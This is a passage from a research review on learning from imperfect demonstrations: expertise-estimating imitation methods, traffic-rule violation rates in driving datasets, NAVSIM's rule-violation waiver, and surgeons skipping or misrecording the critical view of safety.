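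The experiments used six simulated demonstrators with expertise from 0.1 to 0.9. Their good actions came from a fully trained policy and their bad ones from an early stage of the same training. The table shows each robot's average reward.

| Simulated robot | Best rival method | Mixture method | Imitating only the good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
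| Swimmer | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

When the researchers lowered every demonstrator's expertise to between 0.05 and 0.15, the mixture method still earned at least 1.8 times as much as the best rival. ILEED did little better than plain copying on most of these tasks. This is expected when the bad behaviour isn't random, but ILEED also couldn't train in the simulator.

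These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers built the data by mixing two policies, exactly as the method assumes. They also used the true share of good data as the share the algorithm treated as good during training. On Ant in the low-expertise test, raising this setting from the correct 10% to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,756. Nobody would know the correct share for a collection of real driving data.

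The careful driver fares better under this method than under ILEED, because being in a minority is no disadvantage. The algorithm can separate tailgating from keeping a safe gap, and it initially labels one of them good by chance. If the expert who checks the labels cares about safety, the careful driver ends up with an α of 0.98 and the tailgaters with 0.02. If the expert cares only about reaching the destination quickly, these values are reversed. The network may also learn the wrong distinction. If the careful driver is the only one who works nights, it might separate night driving from day driving instead.

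### Rewards compatible with every demonstrator

Kim and colleagues do not estimate expertise at all. They start with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short, and keep every reward function r that satisfies

best possible reward under r − demonstrator k's reward under r ≤ b

for all the demonstrators, where b is the limit for demonstrator k. They scale the rewards so that none is negative and the rewards for all combinations of state and action add up to 1. Each new demonstrator can only rule out more rewards, so a poor demonstrator never outvotes a good one at this stage. By contrast, they prove that enough bad demonstrators can outvote a good one in standard IRL, even when the model gives the bad ones a lower β.

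No demonstrator has to be optimal. One guarantee applies if some blend of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and their limits are small. A second applies even if everybody is far from optimal, but only if, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would fall further short than their limit allows, which rules that reward out. The second guarantee therefore needs limits close to each person's true shortfall. Kim and colleagues accept that such limits may be unavailable, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

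Many rewards usually remain, including useless ones that value everything equally. The method picks the reward under which the average demonstrator beats a poor baseline, such as a random policy, by the widest margin.

In one experiment, simulated travellers crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each traveller able to use only one portal. The researchers scored the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With standard IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made errors with the rest. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a fully correct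 answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Standard IRL averaged 32% over one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

For our drivers, suppose the true reward is 1 for a safe gap and 0 for tailgating. The tailgaters fall short by 0.98 and the careful driver by 0.02. Setting every limit to 0.1, as in the grid experiment, rules out the true reward, because the tailgaters fall short by much more than that. With accurate limits, the remaining possible rewards range from the true one to one that rates tailgating 0.02 higher than a safe gap.

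The rule for choosing among them then causes trouble. The average demonstrator tailgates 66% of the time and a random policy 50%, so the widest margin comes from rewarding tailgating as much as the limits allow. The chosen reward puts tailgating 0.02 ahead, and a car that maximised it would always tailgate. Accurate limits are therefore not enough to protect the careful driver. Two additions would be:

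- Kim and colleagues show how to include the information that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount. If we specify that the careful driver beats each tailgater by at least 0.5, the safe gap comes out at least 0.52 ahead.
- If we replace the random baseline with a driver who always tailgates, the rule picks the true reward.

### Clumsiness and shared shortcuts

People are clumsy in different ways, so comparing them reveals what each does wrong. For example, one driver may steer badly while another brakes late. In the portal experiment, each traveller lacked different knowledge, and together they covered each other's gaps. Comparison doesn't reveal a shortcut that everybody takes, because nobody behaves differently.

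If all three drivers tailgate 98% of the time, ILEED estimates the same high expertise for all of them, and IRLEED estimates no personal error for any of them. The mixture method cannot separate the drivers. Slight differences don't help much, because with tailgating rates of 98%, 96% and 94%, the estimated levels of expertise would be so close that the algorithm would reject them and start again. In the feasible-reward method, accurate limits would keep the true reward among the candidates, but with a random baseline the selection rule would still select a reward that favors tailgating.

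Separating shared goals from personal style can make this worse. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) divide each person's reward into a task reward that everyone shares and a strategy reward of their own. They assume that all the demonstrators are nearly optimal at the task. That is reasonable for table tennis, one of their tests, where players win in different ways. But if the demonstrators were drivers who all tailgate, the method would treat tailgating as part of the task.

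Ranking can help even here, when people take the shortcut to different degrees. If three drivers keep gaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, all too short, ranking them by safety would still show that longer gaps are better. T-REX could then favour a gap longer than any in the records, though the ranking would not show how long the gap should be.

None of the experiments on ILEED, IRLEED, the mixture method or the feasible-reward method included demonstrators who were known to be skilled but reckless. The weaker demonstrators acted at random, had random errors in their rewards, were only partly trained, lacked knowledge or were less able people. Some of ILEED's tests involved lava or moving obstacles, but the simulated demonstrators who ran into them did so because of random noise. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore evidence that the methods can filter out incompetence. To test them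 on recklessness, researchers could mix two of Jang and colleagues' skilled but unsafe robots with one careful robot, withhold the safety labels, and see which robot each method rates as the expert.

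## Driving records that break traffic rules

Researchers use recordings of real traffic to train and score driving systems, and these recordings contain many violations of stated rules. Published violation rates range from almost zero to more than 50%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between drivers, but much of it comes from what researchers chose to count as a violation.

### How often drivers break the rules

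*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets. Cars fitted with sensors recorded Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and drones filmed DeepUrban. The researchers cut the recordings into 11-second scenes and flagged each road user, or "agent", who crossed a threshold. They set the speed threshold at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, because it is close to the usual urban limit in Germany and the US. The table shows the share of agents flagged in each dataset, using the training portion where there is one.

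| Dataset | Agents | Speed above 14 m/s | Braking or accelerating above 6 m/s² | Under 2 s from a collision | Crossing a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 40.9 million | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| nuPlan | 12.9 million | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Argoverse 2 | 8.1 million | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| DeepUrban | 0.9 million | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

Kurenkov and colleagues also checked the German rule that drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in town. At most 0.04% of agents broke it in any dataset. Yet in every dataset except Lyft, at least a quarter of the measured sideways distances between vehicles and cyclists were below 1.5 metres. The two figures probably differ because most agents never pass a cyclist, which makes close passing look extremely rare when it is counted per agent.

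*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German road law into formulas that a computer can check. Each formula has a premise and a conclusion that must hold whenever the premise does. For example, whenever a car crosses a lane boundary, it must be a safe distance ahead of the car behind it. Exceptions, such as dense traffic, become part of the premise.

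They applied these formulas to recordings of merging traffic on a German road and a Chinese highway. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. About 1% of vehicles in Germany and more than 2% in China failed to take turns when two lanes merged. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The rate of unsafe lane changes was close to zero when measured against the length of the whole recording, because the formula checks each lane change at only one instant.

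Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, measured how far drivers departed from two norms in Waymo's recordings from six US cities. One is the common advice to stay three seconds behind the car ahead, and the other is the speed limit. Their scores are

distance score = gap to the car ahead / distance travelled in three seconds,

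speed score = speed limit / speed,

with a maximum of 1 for each. The average was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of drivers always kept the three-second distance, and more than 60% always kept to the limit. Almost all the speed scores were above 0.75, which corresponds to driving a third faster than the limit.

Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that drivers depart further from the distance rule than from the speed limit. The averages are weak evidence for this, because the two scales differ. A driver who leaves half the recommended gap scores 0.5 for distance, but scoring 0.5 for speed requires driving at twice the limit. The samples differ too. The distance analysis includes drivers with nobody in front of them, who automatically score 1. The speed analysis leaves out cars travelling below 80% of the limit, which would also have scored 1.

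*SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, based on 22.8 hours of drone footage of six intersections with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. At one site in Chongqing, 18.06% of motor vehicles ran a red light, and at another 14.04% did. (These seem to be percentages of the vehicles that crossed the stop line.) At a third site in Chongqing, 52.86% crossed a solid line just before the stop line, compared with 20.98% in Tianjin. Bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles in Tianjin ran red lights 41.71% of the time.

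### Why the rates are not comparable

Researchers use tests that give conflicting results even for a single norm, such as leaving enough room in front. Chinese law sets exact distances for expressways, and *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turns them into automatic checks. The table shows which gaps would pass each test when a driver follows another car and both are travelling at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h).

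| Test | Gap needed | 15 m | 40 m | 55 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US three-second advice | 60 m | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Chinese expressway rule | 50 m | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| German safe distance, with a one-second reaction time and equal brakes | 20 m | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| At least 2 seconds from a collision | None | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last test assumes that both cars will keep their current speeds, so it passes any gap between two cars travelling at the same speed. The German result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. With no reaction time and equal brakes, the driver could follow at any distance and still stop in time. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study, which they attribute to having allowed for reaction time.

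A fixed speed threshold creates similar problems. A threshold of 14 m/s flags law-abiding drivers on a road with a 45 mph (20 m/s) limit, and it misses someone speeding at 13 m/s on a street with a 25 mph (11 m/s) limit.

Some formal rules are stricter than any sensible reading of the law. On a Chinese expressway with three or more lanes in each direction, the minimum speed in the fastest lane is 110 km/h unless a sign sets a different limit. Yu and colleagues tested their software on recordings of congested highways, where many drivers drove below the minimum only because they were stuck in traffic. At intersections, the software allowed no deviation from a perfect arc, so it flagged many drivers for leaving their path.

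Other thresholds are so lenient that almost nobody breaks them. The law does not specify how long a car may straddle a lane line, so Yu and colleagues set the limit at six seconds after finding that 99.92% of recorded lane changes took less. A limit chosen this way may be reasonable for spotting unusual driving, but it cannot detect a bad habit that most drivers share.

### How much may be measurement error

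Some recorded speeds in the Lyft data approach 100 m/s, or 360 km/h, which Kurenkov and colleagues attribute to noise. They calculate speed from the change in a car's position between frames a tenth of a second apart, and acceleration from the change in speed. If a sensor places a car 10 centimetres too far forward in one frame, the calculated speed rises by 1 m/s and then falls by 2 m/s in the next step. The fall looks like braking at 20 m/s², harder than an ordinary car can brake.

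The acceleration figures therefore help show how noisy each dataset is. In Argoverse 2, more than one agent in nine seems to brake or accelerate harder than 6 m/s² within a few seconds, which is implausible for ordinary traffic. In both Argoverse 2 and Lyft, more agents exceed this threshold than the speed threshold, so noise could account for much of the apparent speeding. In DeepUrban, 3.01% of agents exceed the speed threshold but almost none show extreme acceleration. Those speeds are probably real, though they may have been legal there.

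Small measurement errors can also affect the detection of solid-line crossings. The median distance over the line was between 0.11 and 0.24 metres across the datasets, and an error of that size in a car's estimated width or position could create a false violation or hide a real one. Some Lyft vehicles appeared to be more than 3 metres over the line, probably because the software had their direction or size wrong.

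Li and colleagues identify red-light running automatically by matching each vehicle's path to the signal for its lane. They acknowledge that errors in the map, the signal matching or the tracking carry over into the labels, and they have not yet done a large manual check. Random errors are unlikely to explain the whole 18.06%. If only 1% of drivers really ran the light, the software would have had to mislabel about 17% of the rest. A systematic error, such as matching a busy lane to the wrong signal, could produce that many false labels. Chinese law also allows drivers to turn right on red if they don't obstruct anyone, and the paper does not describe an exemption for these turns.

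### What the records reveal about cause

These problems affect how many violations researchers find. Inferring a risk attitude also requires knowing why drivers committed them, and the records contain little evidence about that.

Enforcement may affect which rules drivers break. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that drivers respect speed limits more than following distances partly because the penalties are higher. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about traffic lights. They report that every signal violation in a 20-minute recording from Tianjin involved a yellow light, and they point out that China punishes running a red light much more severely. However, one violation they illustrate from the same recording is a car crossing on red. The high rates of red-light running in Chongqing also suggest that severe penalties are not enough by themselves, unless those rates are mostly error.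 Neither study compared places or periods with different levels of enforcement.

Road layout also seems to matter. At one Chongqing site, 52.86% of vehicles crossed a solid line, compared with 23.66% at another. National law is the same at both, and the drivers probably have similar attitudes to risk, but the first site is unusually narrow. Drivers there may have less room to stay in their lane, or may gain more by leaving it.

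The Chongqing site with the most red-light running also shows that a single measure can mislead. Li and colleagues recorded the time gaps that turning drivers accepted in front of oncoming vehicles. The median at this site was 7.55 seconds, the longest of the six, compared with 3.60 seconds in Changchun. A system would rate the Chongqing drivers as the boldest in the dataset if it learned from red-light running, but as the most cautious if it learned from accepted gaps. However, the Chongqing site had few such gaps, and Li and colleagues consider gap choice to be related to layout, visibility and the space available.

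The effects of traffic conditions and local custom are also hard to separate. German law requires drivers to overtake at a substantially higher speed than the car they are passing. Esterle and colleagues found that drivers broke this rule much more often in the Chinese recording than in the German one. They suggest that the law, local drivers' interpretation of "substantially", or the traffic conditions may have differed, and they leave the question to future work.

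The records also rarely separate habitual offenders from people who made a single mistake, because most tracks last only seconds and nothing links one driver's trips. The records don't show whether a driver was tired, in a hurry or wrong about the danger.

A before-and-after comparison at the same intersection would be more informative. If red-light running fell sharply after a city installed a camera, most of the earlier violations must have been avoidable, which would be evidence against slips and lack of skill as explanations. The comparison still would not distinguish drivers who knowingly cut corners from drivers who underestimated the danger, because a fine deters both.

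### Excusing the machine when the human broke the rule

Designers of driving tests have to decide how to treat these violations without knowing their causes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. A driving system receives camera images from a real scene and plans the next four seconds, and the benchmark scores the plan in a simulator. If the human driver in the recording broke a rule, the benchmark waives the penalty for a system that breaks the same rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a new driving system on NAVSIM v2 in *Code WAM* and write out the scoring calculation in full.

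For a recorded scene, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The simulator runs the machine's plan and gives it nine scores between 0 and 1. It also scores the human's recorded driving.
2. If the human scored 0 on an item, the machine's score on that item becomes 1. The only item without this waiver is the one that compares the machine's successive plans.
3. The benchmark multiplies four scores together: causing no collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A single 0 makes the whole result 0.
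4. It takes a weighted average of the other five. Progress and time to collision have a weight of 5 each. Lane keeping, smoothness and consistency with the previous plan have a weight of 2 each.
5. It multiplies the results of steps 3 and 4.

Suppose a slow queue blocks the lane. The human in the recording passes it by driving 8 metres in the oncoming lane within a second. The benchmark gives 0 for direction once that distance reaches 6 metres, and the human also scores 0 for lane keeping. One machine copies the manoeuvre, while another waits behind the queue and makes less progress. Both machines score 1 on every measure not shown in the table.

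| | Machine that passes | Machine that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction | 0, raised to 1 | 1 |
| Lane keeping | 0, raised to 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score without the waiver | 0 | 0.78 |
| Score with the waiver | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The waiver raises the passing machine's score from the worst possible to (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.97, clearly ahead of the machine that obeyed the rule. The lead depends on how much progress the waiting machine loses. The benchmark measures progress against a reference planner, so if that planner would also have waited, the two machines would score about the same.

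The full benchmark then tests the machine again, without the waiver, from artificial starting points near where its first plan would have taken it. It averages these scores, giving more weight to starting points closer to where the plan ended. A starting point exactly there has a weight of 1, and one half a metre to the side has a weight of 0.29. If the passing machine scores 0.9 from the first point and 0.4 from the second, the weighted average is 0.79. The final score is the product of the two stages, 0.97 × 0.79 = 0.76. Without the waiver, the first-stage score would be 0, and so would the final score.

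Cao and colleagues introduced the waiver because breaking a rule can be the right thing to do. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around a stationary obstacle. The waiver also prevents undeserved penalties caused by errors in the data, which is a substantial advantage because such errors are common in driving datasets. If the map wrongly marks a lane as oncoming, the human will seem to break the rule too, so the machine won't be penalized.

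The calculation is the same whatever the human's reason was. If a broken-down lorry blocked the lane, 0.97 is a fair score for passing it. If the human broke the rule to save half a minute and put much of the risk on oncoming drivers, the benchmark rewards the machine for doing the same. Training a system to maximise this score would teach it to break rules for convenience wherever the recorded humans did. On records like those from Chongqing, the waiver would switch off the red-light test for nearly one crossing in five, assuming the labels are right.

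Some protection remains, because the benchmark applies the waiver to each item separately. A machine that passes the queue and comes too close to an oncoming car still loses its score for time to collision, unless the human did too. But in the version that *Code WAM* describes, the benchmark can penalise a milder violation while excusing a more serious one, because the waiver applies only when the human scores 0. A human who drives 4 metres in the oncoming lane within a second scores 0.5 for direction, so a machine that copied the human exactly would lose half its score.

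Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety", and suggest refining it. One option would be to require evidence of a good reason for the violation, such as a stationary object in the lane. Another would be to have people review the scenes where humans broke rules and decide which violations to excuse. Both would take more work than an automatic comparison with the human.

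### When common behaviour met the written rule

Regulators have been less willing to excuse a machine for driving as people do. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs when the intersection looks clear, and Tesla built this behaviour into a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. On roads with low speed limits, the cars could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. The reason for the recall was the danger of entering an intersection without stopping, although Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

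A waiver like NAVSIM's would have excused these rolling stops wherever the recorded human also failed to stop. The regulator's approach avoids guessing why people roll through stop signs, but it also forbids rolling stops at empty intersections with a clear view, where the danger may be very small.

Speed has been harder to settle. A further recall in 2023 covered about 363,000 Teslas, again for failing to stop fully at stop signs, but also for responding slowly to changes in the speed limit and for the way the software handled drivers' requests to exceed it. Tesla later offered a choice of speed profiles, including a particularly fast one called "Mad Max", and in October 2025 NHTSA said it was seeking information from the company about that mode. Such a setting lets the person in the car choose the driving style directly, so the system no longer has to infer it from records, but people outside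 the car share the risk without having a say in the choice.

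## Surgical records that skip safety steps

Surgeons also have stated norms, and reviewers can check one of the best known on video. It applies to keyhole removal of the gallbladder, a very common operation in which the surgeon clips and cuts the artery that supplies the gallbladder and the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The main bile duct runs close by and can look like the cystic duct. A surgeon who cuts the main bile duct by mistake may leave the patient needing complex repair surgery or, in rare cases, a new liver. Grüter, Daams and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, put the rate of bile duct injuries at around 0.5% for keyhole surgery, compared with 0.1–0.2% for open surgery.

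### The check before the cut

In 1995, Strasberg and colleagues proposed a check called the critical view of safety (CVS). Before cutting anything, the surgeon should meet three criteria:

1. The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver's own duct and the lower edge of the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
2. The lowest third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver.
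3. Two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder.

Dutch guidelines make this the standard safety method and ask surgeons to record in the operation note whether they achieved it. If the anatomy is too unclear, surgeons can switch to a "bail-out" procedure, such as removing only part of the gallbladder or converting to open surgery.

The evidence that the check prevents injuries is weaker than the check's status suggests. Sgaramella, Gurrado and colleagues (2020), in *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, analysed 604 operations in 30 Italian surgical departments. Surgeons injured bile ducts in 4 of the 159 operations without the critical view and 1 of the 445 with it. But the analysis left out 35 operations that surgeons converted to open surgery, five of them because of a bile duct injury, so it excluded as many injuries as it counted. Difficult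 anatomy also makes the check harder to complete and an injury more likely, so incomplete checks and injuries would tend to occur together even if the check did nothing. A surgeon who skips the check may therefore reasonably believe that the extra danger is small.

### What the Sichuan videos show

In *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared surgeons' knowledge of the critical view of safety (CVS) with their practice. Their video competition in Sichuan, China, collected 169 recordings from 124 surgeons at 67 hospitals, all made within 18 days. Software scored each CVS criterion from 0 to 2, and three experts corrected the results. A total of 5 or 6 counted as achieving CVS. Nine operations went straight to a bail-out procedure, which left 160 to score.

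| | Gallbladder not inflamed | Gallbladder inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Operations scored | 99 | 61 |
| Full marks for clearing the triangle | 17% | 28% |
| Full marks for freeing the lowest third | 19% | 11% |
| Full marks for showing two structures | 52% | 56% |
| CVS achieved | 18.18% | 9.84% |

The difference between the last two percentages could be due to chance. Inflammation makes the operation harder, but it can't be the main reason for the low rates, since more than four in five operations without much inflammation also failed to achieve CVS. Higher rates are possible. In *Critical View of Safety*, a study of 309 operations by a single surgeon, the surgeon achieved CVS in 79.9%.

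The competitors also received a questionnaire, and 105 gave valid answers. Of these, 81% chose the correct description of the basic concept, but only five identified all three criteria without error. That figure probably understates their working knowledge, because they had to choose the criteria from ten pieces of advice on avoiding injuries, and anyone who added a sensible fourth precaution got the question wrong. People can evidently complete the check without being able to list its parts, since the five surgeons who made no error submitted only six videos, and at least 18 of the 24 successful operations were therefore by surgeons who made an error or didn't answer the questionnaire.

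Jin and colleagues then looked for answers that predicted failure. The odds ratios below compare surgeons who gave a particular answer with those who did not. A ratio of 10 means that those who gave it had ten times the odds of scoring 0–2 rather than 5–6.

| Surgeon's answer | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usually performs the steps in an unconventional order | 12.4 | 3.0–50.7 |
| Misunderstands the second criterion | 8.9 | 1.6–48.6 |
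| Misunderstands the third criterion | 8.2 | 1.3–52.1 |
| Does not mistake "fundus-first" dissection for a criterion | 0.12 | 0.03–0.47 |

Fundus-first dissection, a fallback for difficult cases, starts from the far end of the gallbladder. The intervals are very wide because so few operations succeeded.

Jin and colleagues conclude that knowledge affects CVS more than execution does. The middle two rows support a role for knowledge, but the largest ratio is little evidence of the cause. The questionnaire's definition of the conventional order includes freeing the lowest third of the gallbladder before cutting, which is also the second criterion. Surgeons who say they usually work in a different order are therefore close to saying that they usually skip part of the check, and the videos confirm it. They may never have learned the conventional order, or they may have dropped it to save time.

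Other answers suggest that ignorance is only part of the explanation. Based on the percentages, 54 surgeons correctly identified the second criterion, but only 27 said they routinely considered it when operating. At least 27 therefore knew that this step was part of the check but did not routinely consider it. Some may be cutting corners, and others may think the step is unnecessary in easy cases.

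Surgeons also rated how much they favoured speed over delicacy in each phase, on a scale from 0 to 10. In secondary phases, such as detaching the gallbladder from the liver, most leaned towards speed. In the critical phase, when they clear the triangle, many chose one extreme or the other. The study provides no evidence that surgeons who chose speed in the critical phase failed the check more often, because the final statistical model included only the four answers in the table. However, with 24 successes, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

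The surgeons also chose which operations to submit, and they picked ones they thought were good. The true rates are therefore probably lower. In a separate database of 415 videos from the same part of China, surgeons achieved CVS in only 5%. A surgeon who knew that a video showed a skipped safety step would have had a reason to send a different one. Many sent such videos, which suggests that they didn't notice the omission or didn't think it mattered. However, they had only 18 days of operations to choose from, and some may have expected a quick operation to impress the judges.

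A better test would record the same surgeons twice, once as usual and once after telling them that judges would score the three criteria, without explaining them. Only surgeons who knew the check but usually skipped it would improve.

### Operation notes and video

A learning system that relies on surgeons' notes to avoid scoring videos might count safety steps that were not completed. Nijssen, Schreinemakers and colleagues (2015), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, compared notes with videos at a Dutch hospital. For 65 operations that led to complications, surgeons recorded the critical view of safety (CVS) in 80%, but reviewers found it in only 10.8%. None of the 11 videos of operations with a bile duct injury showed CVS, although surgeons had recorded it in 73% of these cases.

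The 10.8% applies only to operations with complications. In a comparison group of 75 planned operations without complications, the notes recorded CVS in 97.3% and reviewers found it in 72%. Since 8.8% of all patients at the hospital had complications, reviewers would probably have found CVS in about two-thirds of all operations.

The large difference between the two groups is also puzzling, because the most common complications were unexplained abdominal pain and wound infections, which CVS is not meant to prevent. Harder operations or generally less careful surgery may have caused both the missing check and the complications.

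A false note could reflect a mistaken belief, a habit of always writing the same sentence, or a lie. Nijssen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their study whether surgeons believed what they wrote. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, suggest several causes: surgeons write from memory, hospital templates are worded as if CVS was achieved, and the threat of lawsuits may encourage surgeons to claim it. Surgeons recorded CVS in 92.5% of 279 operations, while a majority of three expert reviewers found it in 74.2%. Surgeons recorded the failure in only seven of the 72 operations that the experts judged to have failed the check. Software that analysed the videos identified 62 of those 72, but also rejected 63 operations that the experts had accepted.

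The experts are an imperfect standard too, since all three agreed on only 75% of the videos. Grüter and colleagues found similar disagreement when a surgeon and a trainee each scored 283 Dutch videos. The surgeons considered CVS satisfactory in 150 videos (53%) and the trainees in 128 (45%). They agreed on 71% of the videos, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Both were satisfied with 35% of the videos, and at least one with 64%. The reviewers had no training in the scoring tool, which may explain some of the disagreement. A system trained on such scores would learn a different standard depending on who gave them.

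### What happens after training or monitoring

If surgeons start completing a check they used to miss, the change is evidence about why they missed it. Dayan and colleagues report that in an earlier quality-improvement programme, which used software to analyse operation videos, the CVS rate rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months.

Patients' anatomy does not change in three months, and surgeons' manual skill probably changes little. If the cases were equally difficult before and after, the same surgeons could therefore have avoided about half of the original failures (30 of 60.8 percentage points). Those failures are poor evidence of either a lack of dexterity or a fixed preference. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula would imply that surgeons valued completing the check 0.44 units less than skipping it before the programme, and 0.81 units more afterwards. More plausibly, they learned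 something, paid more attention or knew that somebody was watching.

The rise cannot tell us which, because feedback from video both teaches surgeons and holds them to account. Some may also have learned to show the anatomy more clearly to the camera while dissecting as before. Programmes that change one thing at a time are more informative. Jin and colleagues describe several:

- Training raised the average CVS score of five surgeons from 1.75 to 3.75 out of 6, which suggests that they had lacked knowledge. Their average was still below the 5 points needed.
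- A French team introduced a short pause before cutting. The CVS rate had been 15.9% and rose significantly. A pause does not teach anyone the criteria, so this points towards haste or forgetting, although more than half of operations still fell short.
- Gains from education can fade. Surgeons may forget what they learned, or return to a quicker routine when the attention stops.

The pause is itself a safety step that surgeons can skip. Addasi, Al-Sabe' and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, followed 150 operations at a hospital in Jordan. Trainees paused in all 15 of their operations, while consultants paused in 80 of their 135 (59.3%). Each consultant had performed more than 200 of these operations, and a consultant was present whenever a trainee operated, so the consultants very likely knew about the pause.

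This is better evidence against ignorance as the explanation than anything in the Sichuan study, but it does not prove that the consultants were careless. They reported achieving CVS slightly more often than the trainees (69.6% against 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance), and may have felt they could confirm the view without stopping. The trainees may also have paused because their supervisor was watching. Surgeons reported CVS themselves, with no video review.

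In the same study, surgeons reported that they did not achieve CVS in 47 operations, yet they removed the whole gallbladder in all 47. Guidelines recommend considering a bail-out when CVS is not achieved. No bile duct was injured in any of the study's 150 operations, but this is weak evidence of safety because, at the usual injury rate of 0.5%, there would be no injuries in 150 operations about 47% of the time. Because injuries are rare, a surgeon who routinely skips the check may see no reason to stop.

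*Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons' Ability* (El Sayed, Abd El Naser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "CVS Paradox", in which some hospitals report using the technique but their injury rates stay the same. False notes could explain part of it, because a hospital that only claims to use the technique gets no protection from it.

### Errors and personal style

CVS specifies what the surgeon must see before cutting. Other standards specify the order of much smaller movements, and departures from these are harder to judge. JIGSAWS is a public dataset of eight surgeons of varying skill performing practice tasks with a surgical robot, with no patient involved. It divides each task into gestures, such as positioning the needle or pushing it through the material. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li and colleagues,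 2021) examines the dataset for two kinds of error.

An execution error is a mistake in how a gesture is performed. Reviewers found at least one in 345 of 750 suturing gestures (46%) and 159 of 513 needle-passing gestures (31%). In suturing, surgeons needed several attempts or pushed the needle along the wrong path 156 times, moved an instrument out of view 154 times, and dropped the needle only three times. The surgeons could not move the camera, which probably explains many of the out-of-view errors, although they could have kept the instruments visible by pulling the thread differently. Pushing the needle sideways instead of along its curve is more worrying because it could tear real tissue.

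Procedural errors are departures from the standard sequence of gestures. Hutchinson and colleagues counted every transition between gestures that was not in a diagram of accepted transitions. The table shows the average number of these errors per attempt, grouped by the surgeons' self-reported experience.

| Self-declared level | Suturing | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (over 100 hours) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
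| Intermediate (10–100 hours) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Novice (under 10 hours) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Experts made more sequence errors than intermediates in both tasks, and in suturing they made nearly as many as novices. But the groups are tiny. Each surgeon made about five attempts at a task, so the ten expert attempts at suturing probably came from two people. In several attempts, one expert made a transition that no other surgeon made and that Hutchinson and colleagues consider harmless. The novices' errors followed no particular pattern.

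Repetition helps distinguish a slip from a habit, but a habit can be a harmless style or a dangerous shortcut. The diagram can't distinguish the two, because it contains the common transitions, and an uncommon one may be safe. Independent ratings of the work help somewhat. In suturing, attempts with more sequence errors tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.51) and take longer, but in needle passing there was no clear link with ratings or time. The suturing result suggests that many departures from the diagram were mistakes or wasted effort, but it doesn't show that any particular one was.

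How much a departure from the standard order matters depends on what that order protects against. Repositioning a needle twice on a practice pad takes a few seconds. Cutting a duct before identifying it cannot be undone, so the order matters there however experienced the surgeon is. Even in gallbladder surgery, an unusual order can be correct. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, point out that difficult anatomy or disease can make this view unachievable, and that surgeons should recognise this and know the alternatives. A system that marked every fundus-first operation as an error would penalise some surgeons for making the safer choice.

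Methods that estimate expertise by comparing demonstrators would not help, because they could rate an expert as unskilled just for a harmless personal style.

### How surgical robots get their demonstrations

Researchers who train surgical robots by imitation have to decide whose behaviour to copy. Four recent papers illustrate the usual choices:

- Moghani, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *SUFIA-BC*, trained simulated robots on five tasks, such as lifting a needle and pulling back tissue.
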